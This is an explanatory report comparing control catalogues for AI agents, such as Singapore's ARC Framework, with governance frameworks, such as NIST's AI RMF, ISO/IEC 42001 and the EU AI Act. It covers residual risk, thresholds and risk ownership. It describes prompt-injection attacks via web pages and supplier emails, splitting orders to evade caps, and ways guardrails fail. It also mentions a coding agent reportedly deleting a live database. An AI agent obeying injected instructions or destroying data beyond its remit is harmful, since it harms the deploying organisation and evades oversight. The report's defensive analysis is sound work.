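# Technical control frameworks for AI agents and AI governance frameworks: substitution, mapping and residual risk

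## Control catalogues, governance frameworks and residual risk

Two kinds of document can help organisations run AI agents safely. A control catalogue lists technical measures, such as restricted permissions, input filters and logging, usually with the risks each addresses. A governance framework is a standard or guide to how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk and decides what to do about it. People who work on AI safety disagree about how the two relate. Some think good enough technical measures make a framework largely unnecessary. Others would start with the framework, and some want to layer the two.

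An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. For example, an agent that handles routine purchasing for a manufacturer reads suppliers' emails, looks up stock levels, compares quotes, issues a purchase order and checks the confirmation, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

A competent engineer with access to this agent's code and settings can find out which mailboxes and databases it can open, and whether it can add a new supplier or only order from existing ones. The engineer can also check what happens if an email contains a hidden instruction to change the bank details, and whether anything stops an order for a million bolts. But the engineer can't learn from the code who decided that the agent may spend money at all, or who set its limit at $10,000 and not $500. Nor can they learn whose budget takes the loss if it pays a fraudster,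 or who has the authority to switch it off while the buyers complain.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper contains a scenario with much the same agent. To reduce friction in procurement, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert fires, and the logs look legitimate, because every action comes from a trusted identity.

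The remedies in the guidance are mostly technical controls. A technical control is a mechanism in or around an agent that makes a failure less likely or less harmful, such as the narrowest permissions that will do the job or a fresh authorisation check on every request. Runtime guardrails are technical controls that allow, deny, delay, escalate or change an agent's actions while it is running. The ARC Framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency GovTech, is a control catalogue specifically for agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list dozens of technical controls but only three short items under governance, one of which is to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" in policy. Yet the problem in the procurement scenario began when a person chose convenience over security, and in the scenario as described, nobody was responsible for reviewing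 that choice.

### Risk, and what remains of it

Both kinds of document are about risk, and they mostly share a definition of it. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, turn this into arithmetic:

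exposure = likelihood × impact

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company estimates a 20% chance each year that a forged supplier email will lead the purchasing agent to place a fraudulent order, with a loss of $100,000. The inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls are applied, is 0.2 × $100,000, or $20,000 a year. The company then installs a filter that halves the likelihood to 10%, and it caps each order at $10,000. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains with these controls in place, is 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,000 a year.

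The second figure holds only if the attacker gets just one order through. An attacker who splits the theft into ten orders of $10,000 still takes the full $100,000, so the cap does not reduce the loss, and the residual exposure is $10,000, ten times the company's estimate. Real organisations also usually lack a reliable starting figure like the 20%. NIST warns that the field has no agreed, verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that laboratory measurements may differ from those in operation. It adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

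NIST uses two definitions of "residual risk". It takes one from an ISO vocabulary, "risk remaining after risk treatment". NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists the framework's recommended outcomes, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". "Unmitigated" could be read to mean only risks that nobody has tried to reduce. The ISO definition is more useful for agents because it clearly includes the risk that remains when a control only partly works, which is the larger concern. Under either definition, residual risk is rarely zero. NIST says that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because organisations cannot prevent every incident and will waste scarce resources trying.

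An organisation can do four things about a risk. It could avoid the risk by letting the agent draft orders but never send them. It could reduce the risk with a filter, a cap or a human approval step. It could transfer some of the cost through insurance or a contract with the firm that supplied the agent. Or it could accept the risk. Organisations often combine these options, and acceptance tends to come last, because any risk left after the other three must either be accepted or be removed by stopping the activity. An organisation can also accept a risk without noticing, but risk acceptance in the proper sense is a recorded decision to operate despite the residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so.

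An organisation's risk appetite is the amount and type of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims, and this determines how much risk is too much. Quinn and colleagues say that the most senior leaders set the risk appetite. They distinguish it from risk tolerance, which is narrower and easier for an engineer to test. In their example of an email service, the appetite is that email shall be available for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption shall last more than five minutes during core hours. For the purchasing agent, the company's appetite might be to accept occasional small errors in return for faster buying, and its tolerance might be that mistaken orders shall not exceed $2,000 in any week.

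Code can enforce the $2,000 limit, but neither the code nor the governance framework provides a reason for choosing that amount. NIST expressly declines to prescribe a risk tolerance. A framework can, however, assign the choice to a risk owner, the named person or body with authority over a risk and accountability for it. Here the risk owner might be the head of procurement. It should probably not be the engineer who built the integration, who may understand the failure best but has no authority over the purchasing budget.

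It is harder to decide who owns a risk when more than one company is involved. The manufacturer is the deployer, the party that puts the agent to use. The developer, which builds the model or the agent, is often a different firm. NIST notes that the developer may not know how its customers use the system and may not disclose how it measured the risks. The deployer may therefore own a risk that it has no good way to estimate.

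### The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance and is now revising it. The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture, and applies across the other three; one of its outcomes is that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Map establishes what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong, in enough detail to support an initial decision on whether to proceed. Measure covers testing and monitoring, including demonstrating that residual risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. In Manage, the organisation ranks the risks, decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one, documents what remains and assigns responsibility for switching off a system that misbehaves. NIST cautions that these outcomes are not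 a checklist, and the framework does not specify technical controls such as which permissions to remove from a company's purchasing agent.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is a management system standard. It sets requirements for an organisation's processes, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. On its web page for the standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), ISO describes a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting that manages AI risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The certificate therefore covers how the company manages AI, not the purchasing agent itself.

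The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), a national edition with identical text, sets out the central procedure. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses its AI risks against them, chooses how to treat each one, and works out which controls the treatment needs. It then compares those controls with a reference list in Annex A to make sure it has left out nothing necessary, and writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Designated managers must approve both the treatment plan and the acceptance of the residual risks. Annex A holds 38 controls in nine groups, but an organisation need not use all of them and may design its own. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have quite different controls around their agents.

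The EU AI Act is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the other two frameworks and attributes the difference partly to what each one governs. NIST's framework covers the work of managing risk over a system's life, ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's management system, and the Act covers the AI system itself and the parties who supply and use it. The Act prohibits some practices. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and include risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses in areas such as employment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

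Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on whether its intended purpose appears on a list. Ordering bolts does not seem to be listed, but the same agent would probably become high-risk if the company used it to rank applicants for a warehouse job. Raising its spending limit from $50 to $50 million would not obviously change its tier, though under NIST's approach the two limits would pose very different risks. Dhiman also sees a widening gap between AI agents and all three instruments, none of which was designed around agents.

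### Controls on both sides of the line

Governance frameworks contain controls, as control catalogues do. ISO defines a control, in the text reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", which can be a process, a policy, a device or a practice. By that definition, the software that blocks a $10,001 order is a control, and so is the rule that the head of procurement reviews the limit every quarter. A note to the definition adds that controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume, and this applies to both the software and the review.

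Most of the 38 controls in Annex A are organisational. The organisation must document an AI policy, allocate roles, set up a way for staff to report concerns, assess effects on individuals and society, and divide responsibilities with suppliers and customers. A few controls are closer to engineering, such as monitoring a system in operation and keeping event logs while it is in use. Even the logging control requires the organisation only to determine when logging should be on, and does not specify the log's format or how to protect it from tampering. Control catalogues, in turn, often contain plans, reviews and training, so the two kinds of document differ in emphasis. Someone who proposes to replace governance frameworks with a catalogue may therefore still be relying on a fair amount of governance within the catalogue.

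### The older pairing in US federal security

US government agencies have worked with both control catalogues and governance frameworks for years. Their catalogue is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53, 2020), which has 20 families of controls, including access control, incident response, personnel security and risk assessment. When NIST released a draft of the current revision in March 2020, it described the hundreds of controls as a mixture of technical solutions such as encryption, operational strategies such as incident plans, and management approaches such as risk assessments.

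Federal agencies select controls from the catalogue using the process in NIST Special Publication 800-37, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which is a different document from the AI Risk Management Framework. The process dates back to 2005, and a White House budget office circular requires agencies to follow it. After some preparation, an agency categorises a system by the impact of a failure, selects controls, implements them, assesses whether they work, authorises the system to operate and then monitors it. To select controls, the agency starts with an initial set that matches the system's category and tailors it. NIST's stated aim for this step is protection "commensurate with risk". In the authorisation step, a senior official takes responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

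In rough outline, a federal agency using the purchasing agent would first assess how bad it would be if someone corrupted the payment records. Officials would use that assessment to select a starting set of access and logging controls. Engineers would adapt and install the controls, and assessors would test them before anyone allowed the agent to issue an order. Ron Ross, who co-wrote the catalogue, told NIST that an organisation can use it "together with any approach to risk management", so the catalogue does not depend on this particular process. But Ross also put assessing risks before searching for specific controls, so an organisation still needs some process for managing risk.

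NIST is now extending the arrangement to agents by developing overlays, which are selections of controls from a general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* includes plans for one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. The project had "AI" in its title until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order on terminology. The detailed outline NIST has released for comment covers predictive AI, so the agent overlays are still to come.

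The federal case is good evidence that a control catalogue and a governance process can work together. It is weaker evidence that everyone needs both, since federal agencies are required to use them. The overlays also concentrate on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An error that involves no attacker, such as an agent misreading a quote and ordering ten times too many bolts, is at best on the edge of that scope.

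Three questions remain open for AI agents. The first is whether a company with strong enough technical controls could skip a governance framework, or whether a company certified under a framework could stop worrying about its controls. The second is how control catalogues and governance frameworks map onto each other. Organisations often answer this with a crosswalk, a table that links items in one framework to items in another, but NIST warns readers of its own crosswalks not to assume equivalence from the table alone. The third is who is responsible for the remaining loss when controls fail, for example when a filter misses a forged email and a cap on orders does not stop the agent from spending the money.

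## How a control catalogue for AI agents works

Khoo, Foo and Lee, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, present the ARC Framework as a procedure. An organisation works out what parts its agent has and what it can do, looks up the resulting risks, sets aside those it considers too small to matter, and adopts controls against the rest. They released the paper in December 2025, and a version without the appendices appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They call ARC a "technical governance framework" and expect a central governance team to run it. But most of ARC is a list of risks with technical controls for each, so it is a control catalogue with a method for using it.

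### Where ARC looks for risk

ARC traces every risk to components, design or capabilities. Components are the parts of a single agent: the language model, its tools, its instructions and its memory. Design is how the agents in a system connect, what each one has permission to do, and how people monitor them. Capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own.

The 13 capabilities fall into three groups. The cognitive group covers planning, delegating to other agents and choosing tools. The interaction group ranges from ordinary conversation and web search to official communication and business transactions. The operational group covers running code, managing files and data, and changing system settings. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would have at least planning, conversation, file and data management, and business transactions. If its emails commit the company to anything,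 it would also have official communication.

A capability needs both an action and the means to perform it. In GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework*, an agent with access to a computer terminal but no permission to execute commands does not have the capability to run code. Likewise, if the manufacturer lets its agent draft orders but never send them, the agent does not have the business transactions capability, so the assessment excludes the risks attached to it.

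Khoo and colleagues sort controls by capability rather than by tool because many different products search the web, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can both read proposed changes and commit new code. A list of controls for each tool would be enormous and soon out of date. They also think that people without technical training find actions easier to reason about than tools, which seems right. A head of procurement can judge whether an agent should spend money, but probably not whether it should have a particular connector.

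The further claim that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier is weaker. An agent that can only make payments, with a limit of $50 million, has fewer capabilities than one that plans, searches the web and reads files, but it could do far more damage. ARC addresses this later, when the organisation scores each risk for its own setting.

### From a failure to an entry in the register

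Khoo and colleagues identify three ways an agent can go wrong. In agent failure, the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong goal without being attacked. In external manipulation, someone tricks the agent. In tool or resource malfunction, something the agent depends on breaks, is inadequate or has already been compromised by an attacker.

The consequences, called hazards, fall into nine categories. Four concern security: harm to data, to applications, to infrastructure and networks, and to identity and access management. The other five concern safety: illegal activity (including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons), discriminatory or hateful content, inappropriate content, danger to users, and the spread of false information.

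Each entry in ARC's risk register must have a source, a failure mode and at least one hazard. One of the paper's examples is "Overwhelming the database with poor, inefficient, or repeated queries". Its source is the file and data management capability, the failure mode is agent failure, and the hazards are to applications and infrastructure.

The scheme has 20 possible sources (4 components, 3 aspects of design and 13 capabilities), which allows 20 × 3 × 9 = 540 combinations. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that many of these make no sense, and suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* now has 46 risks and 88 controls. Requiring evidence keeps speculation out of the register, but it also favours failures already seen or demonstrated, while agents keep acquiring new abilities.

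The hazard list has no category for plain financial loss. The register covers transactions outside an agent's approved limits, but if an agent orders ten times too many bolts within those limits, with no attacker involved, the error is hard to place among the nine hazards.

Controls come at three levels. Organisations must adopt cardinal controls as written, such as logging all of the language model's inputs and outputs. They should adopt or meaningfully adapt standard controls, such as human approval before high-impact actions. Khoo and colleagues recommend best practice controls for high-risk systems. One such control for business transactions is confirming a suspicious transaction through a separate channel, such as a phone call.

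The levels are less distinct in practice. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* uses the logging control to show how to adapt a control, even though that control is supposed to be adopted as it stands. A small organisation without a central logging system can write the logs to daily files and have its security team review them weekly. GovTech also recommends a "comply-or-explain" approach, in which a team may depart from a control if it gives its reasons. So the levels seem to indicate how hard it should be to justify departing from a control, and they are less binding than the word "must" implies.

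Adapting a control can greatly change its effect. GovTech's guide offers two versions of the human approval control. In one, a manager approves any transaction above $1,000 through a workplace chat tool and a director approves anything above $10,000. In the other, for a financial firm, two people approve every transaction, with a text message to confirm those above $50,000. A company could apply either version to the purchasing agent and report that it had adopted the control. Most small orders would go through without human approval under the first version, while two members of staff would have to approve hundreds of orders a day under the second.

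### Prompt injection, from web page to controls

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Khoo and colleagues trace an attack through malicious websites from beginning to end, using an imaginary agent called Researcher that takes a question, plans its research, searches the web and writes a report.

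The source of the risk is the capability to search the internet. An agent without web access can't open a malicious page, though it may encounter the same attack in a file. The failure mode is external manipulation. Any of the nine hazards could result, because a hijacked agent may do whatever its other capabilities allow. The company then scores impact and likelihood out of five. Impact gets a 4 because the damage could spread beyond the system and harm the company's reputation. Likelihood gets a 5 because people have demonstrated the attack in real cases, and an attacker needs no access to the system, only a web page that the agent will visit.

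The register recommends three controls:

- Input guardrails examine incoming text for signs of an attack before the model acts on it.
- Escape filtering neutralises characters and markup that could make web content look like part of the agent's own instructions.
- Structured retrieval means searching through an interface that returns defined fields, such as a title and a summary, so that the agent does not scrape whole pages.

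Each can fail in an obvious way. A guardrail may not recognise an attack phrased in a new way. Escape filtering does little to stop a malicious instruction written in ordinary English. A summary field holds less text than a web page, but it still has room for an instruction to the agent. Using all three makes some sense because an attack that gets past one may not get past another.

ARC's controls can reduce either the likelihood of a risk or its impact. These three mainly reduce the likelihood that a hidden instruction reaches the model and takes effect. They do little to limit the damage once it has taken effect. That depends on controls listed under other risks, such as narrow permissions and human approval. A team that installed only the three controls listed for prompt injection would therefore have a weaker defence than the full register offers.

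The December 2025 register lists guardrails and structured retrieval as cardinal controls and escape filtering as a standard one. This is manageable for Researcher but would be awkward for a purchasing agent that has to read small suppliers' websites, few of which are likely to offer a structured interface. Its team would have to narrow the agent's job or explain why it departed from a mandatory control.

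### How many controls an agent needs

The register lists what could go wrong with an agent, and the organisation decides which risks matter enough to act on. Under ARC, it scores each risk for impact and likelihood on five-point scales. On the impact scale in GovTech's guide, a loss below $10,000 scores 2, a loss between $10,000 and $100,000 scores 3, one of up to $1 million scores 4 and anything larger scores 5, with matching descriptions for harm to people and breaches of regulation. The likelihood scale uses verbal descriptions, where 3 means the event "may occur under certain circumstances" and 4 means it is likely and has been observed in comparable systems.

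The organisation also sets a relevance threshold, and only risks that reach it require controls. Researcher starts with 38 applicable risks. Its company sets the threshold at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks with 17 controls between them.

The second example, Vibe Coder, builds simple web applications for people who can't program. It can run code, manage files and change system settings, and 48 risks apply to it. One is that it overwrites or deletes a database. The impact of this risk scores 3, because the agent works only in a test environment. Its likelihood scores 4, partly because a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly wiped a live database in 2025. The company in this example is more cautious and sets both thresholds at 3, and 25 of the 48 risks meet both.

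These totals no longer match the register. The current version has 46 risks, so no agent could have 48, and the ten risks that the paper lists for Researcher include numbers 53 and 54. The examples evidently use an earlier, longer list. They still illustrate the method, but 17 is not a reliable count of the controls that a research agent needs today.

The threshold's effect is also hard to judge from the two examples, because they differ in both agent and threshold. Khoo and colleagues attribute Vibe Coder's larger total to both differences. The one risk they work through, the deleted database, would also have passed Researcher's stricter threshold.

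A cleaner test is to keep the agent the same and change only the threshold. Lowering Researcher's likelihood threshold from 4 to 3, to match Vibe Coder's, makes little or no difference, because almost none of the itemised risks score 3 for likelihood. The risk of reproducing personal information does, but its impact score of 2 is too low for it to be included. Lowering the threshold again, to 2, adds at least two risks: plans that fail to meet the user's needs and the reproduction of copyrighted text. The company would then have to consider further controls, such as regular tests of the agent's planning and a filter that declines requests for copyrighted material.

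An agent that GovTech's own staff built allows a fuller count. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* applies ARC to a fact-checking system made up of six agents, and gives scores for all 35 of its risks. Six pass the threshold, and they bring in 13 different controls. GovTech's guide for governance teams offers several sample thresholds for organisations with different appetites for risk, and applying them to the fact-checker's scores gives these results:

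| Sample threshold | Risks that pass |
|---|---|
| Financial institution: impact 3 or more and likelihood 2 or more | 10 |
| "Conservative": impact 3 or more and likelihood 3 or more, or any risk with impact 4 or more | 6 |
| "Moderate": impact 3 or more and likelihood 3 or more | 6 |
| Technology startup: impact 4 or more and likelihood 2 or more | 6 |
| "Aggressive": impact 4 or more and likelihood 3 or more, or any risk with impact 5 | 6 |

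Four of the five thresholds select the same six risks, so for this agent a "conservative" hospital and an "aggressive" startup would get the same list. The financial institution's threshold, which GovTech also describes as conservative, adds four risks: a model trained on poisoned or biased data, instructions that don't separate the system's rules from the user's request, false facts planted in the knowledge base, and early mistakes that spread through later steps. All four score 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood. If an assessor had scored their likelihood as 3, the moderate threshold would have selected them too. The individual scores therefore matter at least as much as the threshold, and the organisation has to judge both.

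GovTech's materials are also inconsistent about how to combine the scores. Its guide for governance teams tests impact and likelihood separately, while the fact-checking example multiplies them and keeps any risk that scores above 9 (3 × 3). Suppose the purchasing agent could cause a loss of more than $1 million, but this is unlikely, so the risk scores 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. Multiplying the scores gives 10, which keeps the risk. Testing them separately against the moderate threshold drops it, because the likelihood is below 3. The two methods therefore give different results for a rare but very large loss, where a company would particularly want a clear answer.

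The product of the likelihood and impact scores is also not an estimate of expected loss, unlike the exposure figure of $20,000 a year for the forged supplier email. The likelihood scale contains no probabilities, and from level 3 upwards each step on the impact scale represents about ten times as much money, so a score of 20 does not mean a risk is twice as costly as one that scores 10.

Another difficulty is that controls already in place lower the risk scores that determine which controls are listed. The company scores the likelihood of a compromised language model at 1 because Researcher already uses verified models from trusted providers. Using only such models is itself a cardinal control, but the low score puts the risk below the threshold, so the control is not among the 17. The company also scores the likelihood of untrusted text being mixed into the agent's instructions at 1, because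 the developers already use markers to separate the two.

These scores treat part of the residual risk as if it were the inherent risk. This does no harm while the existing controls stay in place. But nothing in the list of required controls would stop a developer from later switching to a cheaper model from an unknown supplier, because the assessment relied on a safeguard that it never recorded as a requirement. Scoring every risk as if there were no controls would avoid this problem but make the list longer.

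### What ARC does with residual risk

Khoo and colleagues think it unlikely that any list of technical controls can neutralise every threat to an agent, and they expect significant residual risk even after an organisation has installed several. They name two common causes. A control may be weak in itself, as when a guardrail trained on past attacks fails to recognise a new one. Or two capabilities may combine into a risk that neither has alone. For example, the purchasing agent can read supplier emails, which is fairly harmless, and it can pay suppliers, which is manageable with trusted inputs. But when it can do both, a stranger could email it instructions that lead it to pay out the company's money.

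The register is poorly suited to catching this second kind of risk because it attaches each risk to one component, design aspect or capability. An organisation has to look for the combinations itself. The 13 capabilities form 78 possible pairs, and Khoo and colleagues offer no procedure for working through them.

ARC also has no method for scoring residual risk. GovTech says in its developer guide that it does not provide a standard template because the assessment depends so much on the use case. It suggests asking how harm could still occur despite the controls, and what the limits of those controls are. An organisation could score impact and likelihood again after installing the controls. But ARC gives no estimate of how far a control such as a guardrail should reduce a likelihood score of 5, so the second score would be another judgement with little evidence to support it.

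In the fact-checking example, the team describes three residual risks in words, without scores. Sophisticated prompt injection may still get past the guardrails, so the team will monitor the system for unusual activity. False information may spread from one step to the next, so users will be able to report errors. The system may also misjudge the quality of its sources, especially in technical subjects, so the team will start with small pilots in a few fields and have experts check the answers. These measures are all sensible further controls, but the example does not record who decided that the risk left after them was acceptable.

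The second of these residual risks had come up before. When the team scored its 35 risks, it gave the spread of early mistakes through later steps 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and dropped it because of the threshold. At the end of the assessment, the team listed much the same problem among the three most important remaining risks and called it "particularly likely" for new or complex claims. In the final review, the team therefore caught something that the scoring had missed, which suggests that a team should not forget about a risk because its score was low.

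*ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web application that GovTech built to speed up this process. It uses a language model to suggest an agent's capabilities from its code or description and to propose a score for each risk. A person reviews and edits the results, sets the thresholds, records which controls are in place and writes down the residual risk. In a small pilot at GovTech, participants rated the tool 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all of them said that it cut the time needed by more than half. One participant reported that the tool had missed a capability of his system.

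The pilot is evidence that people find the tool convenient, but it does not show that ARC makes agents safer, because the accuracy score was the participants' own opinion and nobody compared agents with and without the recommended controls. Both papers leave empirical validation of the risks and controls to future work. The register draws on research and real incidents to show that its risks exist, but these do not establish how well the recommended controls work against them.

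### Other catalogues

Singapore has a second set of controls for agents, in an addendum that its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) finalised in June 2026 after a public consultation the year before. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the controls as voluntary. The addendum extends two documents from 2024. According to CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), one sets out security principles for the whole life of an AI system, and the other suggests practical measures for applying them. The agency is concerned with security, whereas ARC also covers safety problems such as hateful content and false information.

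Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published a governance framework for agents that refers readers to GovTech's ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. An organisation that follows both would take its overall approach from the authority's framework and look up specific measures in ARC's register.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, starts from attacks. Its list of threats and mitigations for agents suits security engineers, who look for ways to attack an agent's tools, memory or identity and then choose defences. Khoo and colleagues object that this kind of threat modelling is very complex for developers without security training, and that its controls rely heavily on human oversight. The first objection is fair, but the second also applies to ARC, whose register recommends human approval of high-impact actions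 against several risks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, organises its AI Controls Matrix by security domain, so a user starts from an area such as access management rather than from what a particular agent can do. Crosswalks link some catalogues to governance standards.

A NIST overlay starts with NIST's large general catalogue of controls and narrows it down, whereas ARC starts with an agent's capabilities and builds up a list. NIST intends organisations to use the overlays together with their existing controls and cybersecurity risk management, and says they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. The overlays suit federal agencies well because they already work with the general catalogue. A small company would have much more to learn before it could use one.

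NIST released a concept paper for the project in August 2025. Besides the two overlays for agents, NIST plans overlays for generative AI assistants, security controls for AI developers, and predictive AI, meaning systems that make forecasts or classifications from data. The predictive AI outline dates from January 2026, and in early December it was still the most detailed overlay document on the project's page.

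On 20 October 2026 the project's short name changed from COSAiS, for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, to COSIS. The change follows an executive order of 29 September that requires US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The "SI agents" on NIST's page are the same AI agents NIST already planned to cover, not machines that outperform humans. Documents from before the change keep the old wording, so anyone searching for the overlays will need both names.

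## The case for relying on technical controls

The case for relying on technical controls is that enforceable rules should achieve most of what organisations now use governance frameworks to achieve. Suppose the manufacturer has worked through a catalogue such as ARC and installed good controls on its purchasing agent. A gateway checks every tool call, a limit blocks large orders and a log records each decision. Its managers could reasonably ask what a governance framework would add.

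In a moderate version of this case, the company still decides what it wants from the agent, but it puts as many of those decisions as possible into code and spends less on policies, committees and audits. In the extreme version, the code replaces the governance framework. The extreme version is a useful limiting case, but the people who design these controls mostly don't argue for it, and describe their work as a way to implement governance frameworks.

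### What governance frameworks leave out

Governance frameworks set aims and leave organisations to decide how to meet them. *Appendix D* of NIST's AI framework lists "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" among the framework's intended attributes. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out that neither NIST's framework nor the ISO standards define a language for writing rules, a format for describing an agent's actions or a model for running the checks. An organisation can therefore satisfy a framework while its agent lacks meaningful runtime controls. The manufacturer's executives could take responsibility for AI risk, assess it and document it without anyone removing the agent's permission to change a supplier's bank details. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not reveal the problem, because it does not cover the agent itself.

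Agents also act faster than committees meet. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, uses "governance latency" for the delay between deciding on a rule and enforcing it, and multiplies this by the agents' rate of action:

actions under the old rule = actions per day × days of delay

In Sharma's illustration, a healthcare organisation runs 5,000 agents that each make 100 recommendations an hour. If a manual review takes 14 days, the agents make 5,000 × 100 × 24 × 14 = 168 million recommendations before the new rule takes effect. Sharma labels all of them "unsafe", which greatly overstates the danger, since most would probably have been the same under the new rule. The 14 days is also an assumption, and NIST's framework doesn't stop a company from changing a spending limit the same afternoon. But delay can still do harm. If the purchasing agent issues 300 orders a day and a new rule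 would block one in a hundred, a two-week delay lets through 42 bad orders.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, and they recommend a central policy check on each action. In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P similarly tells the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that its draft practices for AI govern institutions and their oversight, but that none governs the agent's action at the moment it happens. He contrasts this with a withdrawal from another bank's cash machine, where the banks verify the card, the account and their own relationship before any cash comes out, and settle with each other later using the record.

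Another argument for technical controls is the record they leave. A policy document shows that a company had a rule, while a runtime check can record which version of the rule applied to a particular order and what the result was. Ordinary logs are less useful because, as Erik P notes, they show what happened but not who authorised it or whether the action was within the agent's remit at the time.

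### Checking what the agent has already done

An agent can break a rule through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. It may have good reason to read a confidential database and to email a supplier, but doing one after the other could leak the data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues from cases like this that some rules can only be enforced while the agent is running. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes the leak less likely but can't rule it out. Ordinary access control can block the agent from sending email altogether, but it usually doesn't account for what the agent has already read.

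Their alternative is a policy engine that every proposed action must pass through. For each rule, the engine looks at the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and a shared record of what other agents have done. It returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the step would break the rule. The same inputs always give the same number, so an auditor can reproduce the decision later. The engine then combines the numbers:

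v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If one rule returns 0.2 and another 0.3, v is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The engine compares v with the company's thresholds and then allows the action, pauses it for a person to review or blocks it.

For example, a rule that totals each week's payments to each supplier could catch an attacker who gets around the purchasing agent's order cap by splitting a theft into smaller orders.

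The formula gives the true probability of a violation only if the rules are independent of each other. Ten rules that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40, even if the same harmless oddity triggered all ten. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of rules may block actions that no single rule would block, and they report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, whose engine uses its scores as indications of severity because the data to calibrate them as probabilities doesn't yet exist. Before the engine can be useful, the company using it also has to define its risk appetite by choosing the thresholds and a "risk budget", the expected number of violations it will tolerate.

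### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a policy card, a standard file that sets out what one deployed agent may do and what evidence it must leave. Both software and auditors can read the card, which has ten sections. Three identify the card's owner and version, the setting in which the agent operates, and the laws and policies that apply. The controls section contains the rules, and the obligations section contains duties such as recording a customer's consent. The monitoring section covers logs and alarms, and another section sets performance targets and lists failures that trigger an immediate review. The last three cover who may change the card, which clauses of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act each section relates to, and where to find supporting documents.

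Each rule names an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which must be to allow, deny or escalate. Mavračić's main example is an agent that makes payments for a British bank's customers. Slightly simplified, its three published rules are:

- **Allow** the payment if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.7, the device is trusted, there is no sanctions match, the amount is at most £2,000 and the customer has paid this payee before.
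- **Escalate** it if the risk score is 0.7 or more, the device is not trusted, the location doesn't match, the payee's screening score is borderline, or the payee is new and the amount is at least £1,000.
- **Deny** it if the customer has not passed identity checks, there is a sanctions match, the account appears to be moving stolen money, or a tampering check has failed.

Take a payment of £1,500 to a familiar payee, with a risk score of 0.3 and no warning signs. Changing one detail at a time gives these results:

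| Change to the payment | Rules that match |
|---|---|
| None | Allow |
| Customer fails the identity check | Deny |
| Location doesn't match | Allow and escalate |
| Amount rises to £3,000 | None |

The last two results show gaps in the published rules, which don't settle whether a payment with a location mismatch should go ahead or wait for a supervisor, and don't cover an ordinary payment of £3,000. Mavračić prints only a selection of the rules, so the full card may deal with both. These gaps took only a few minutes to find and would be much harder to spot in a 40-page payments policy, which is an advantage of writing rules in this form.

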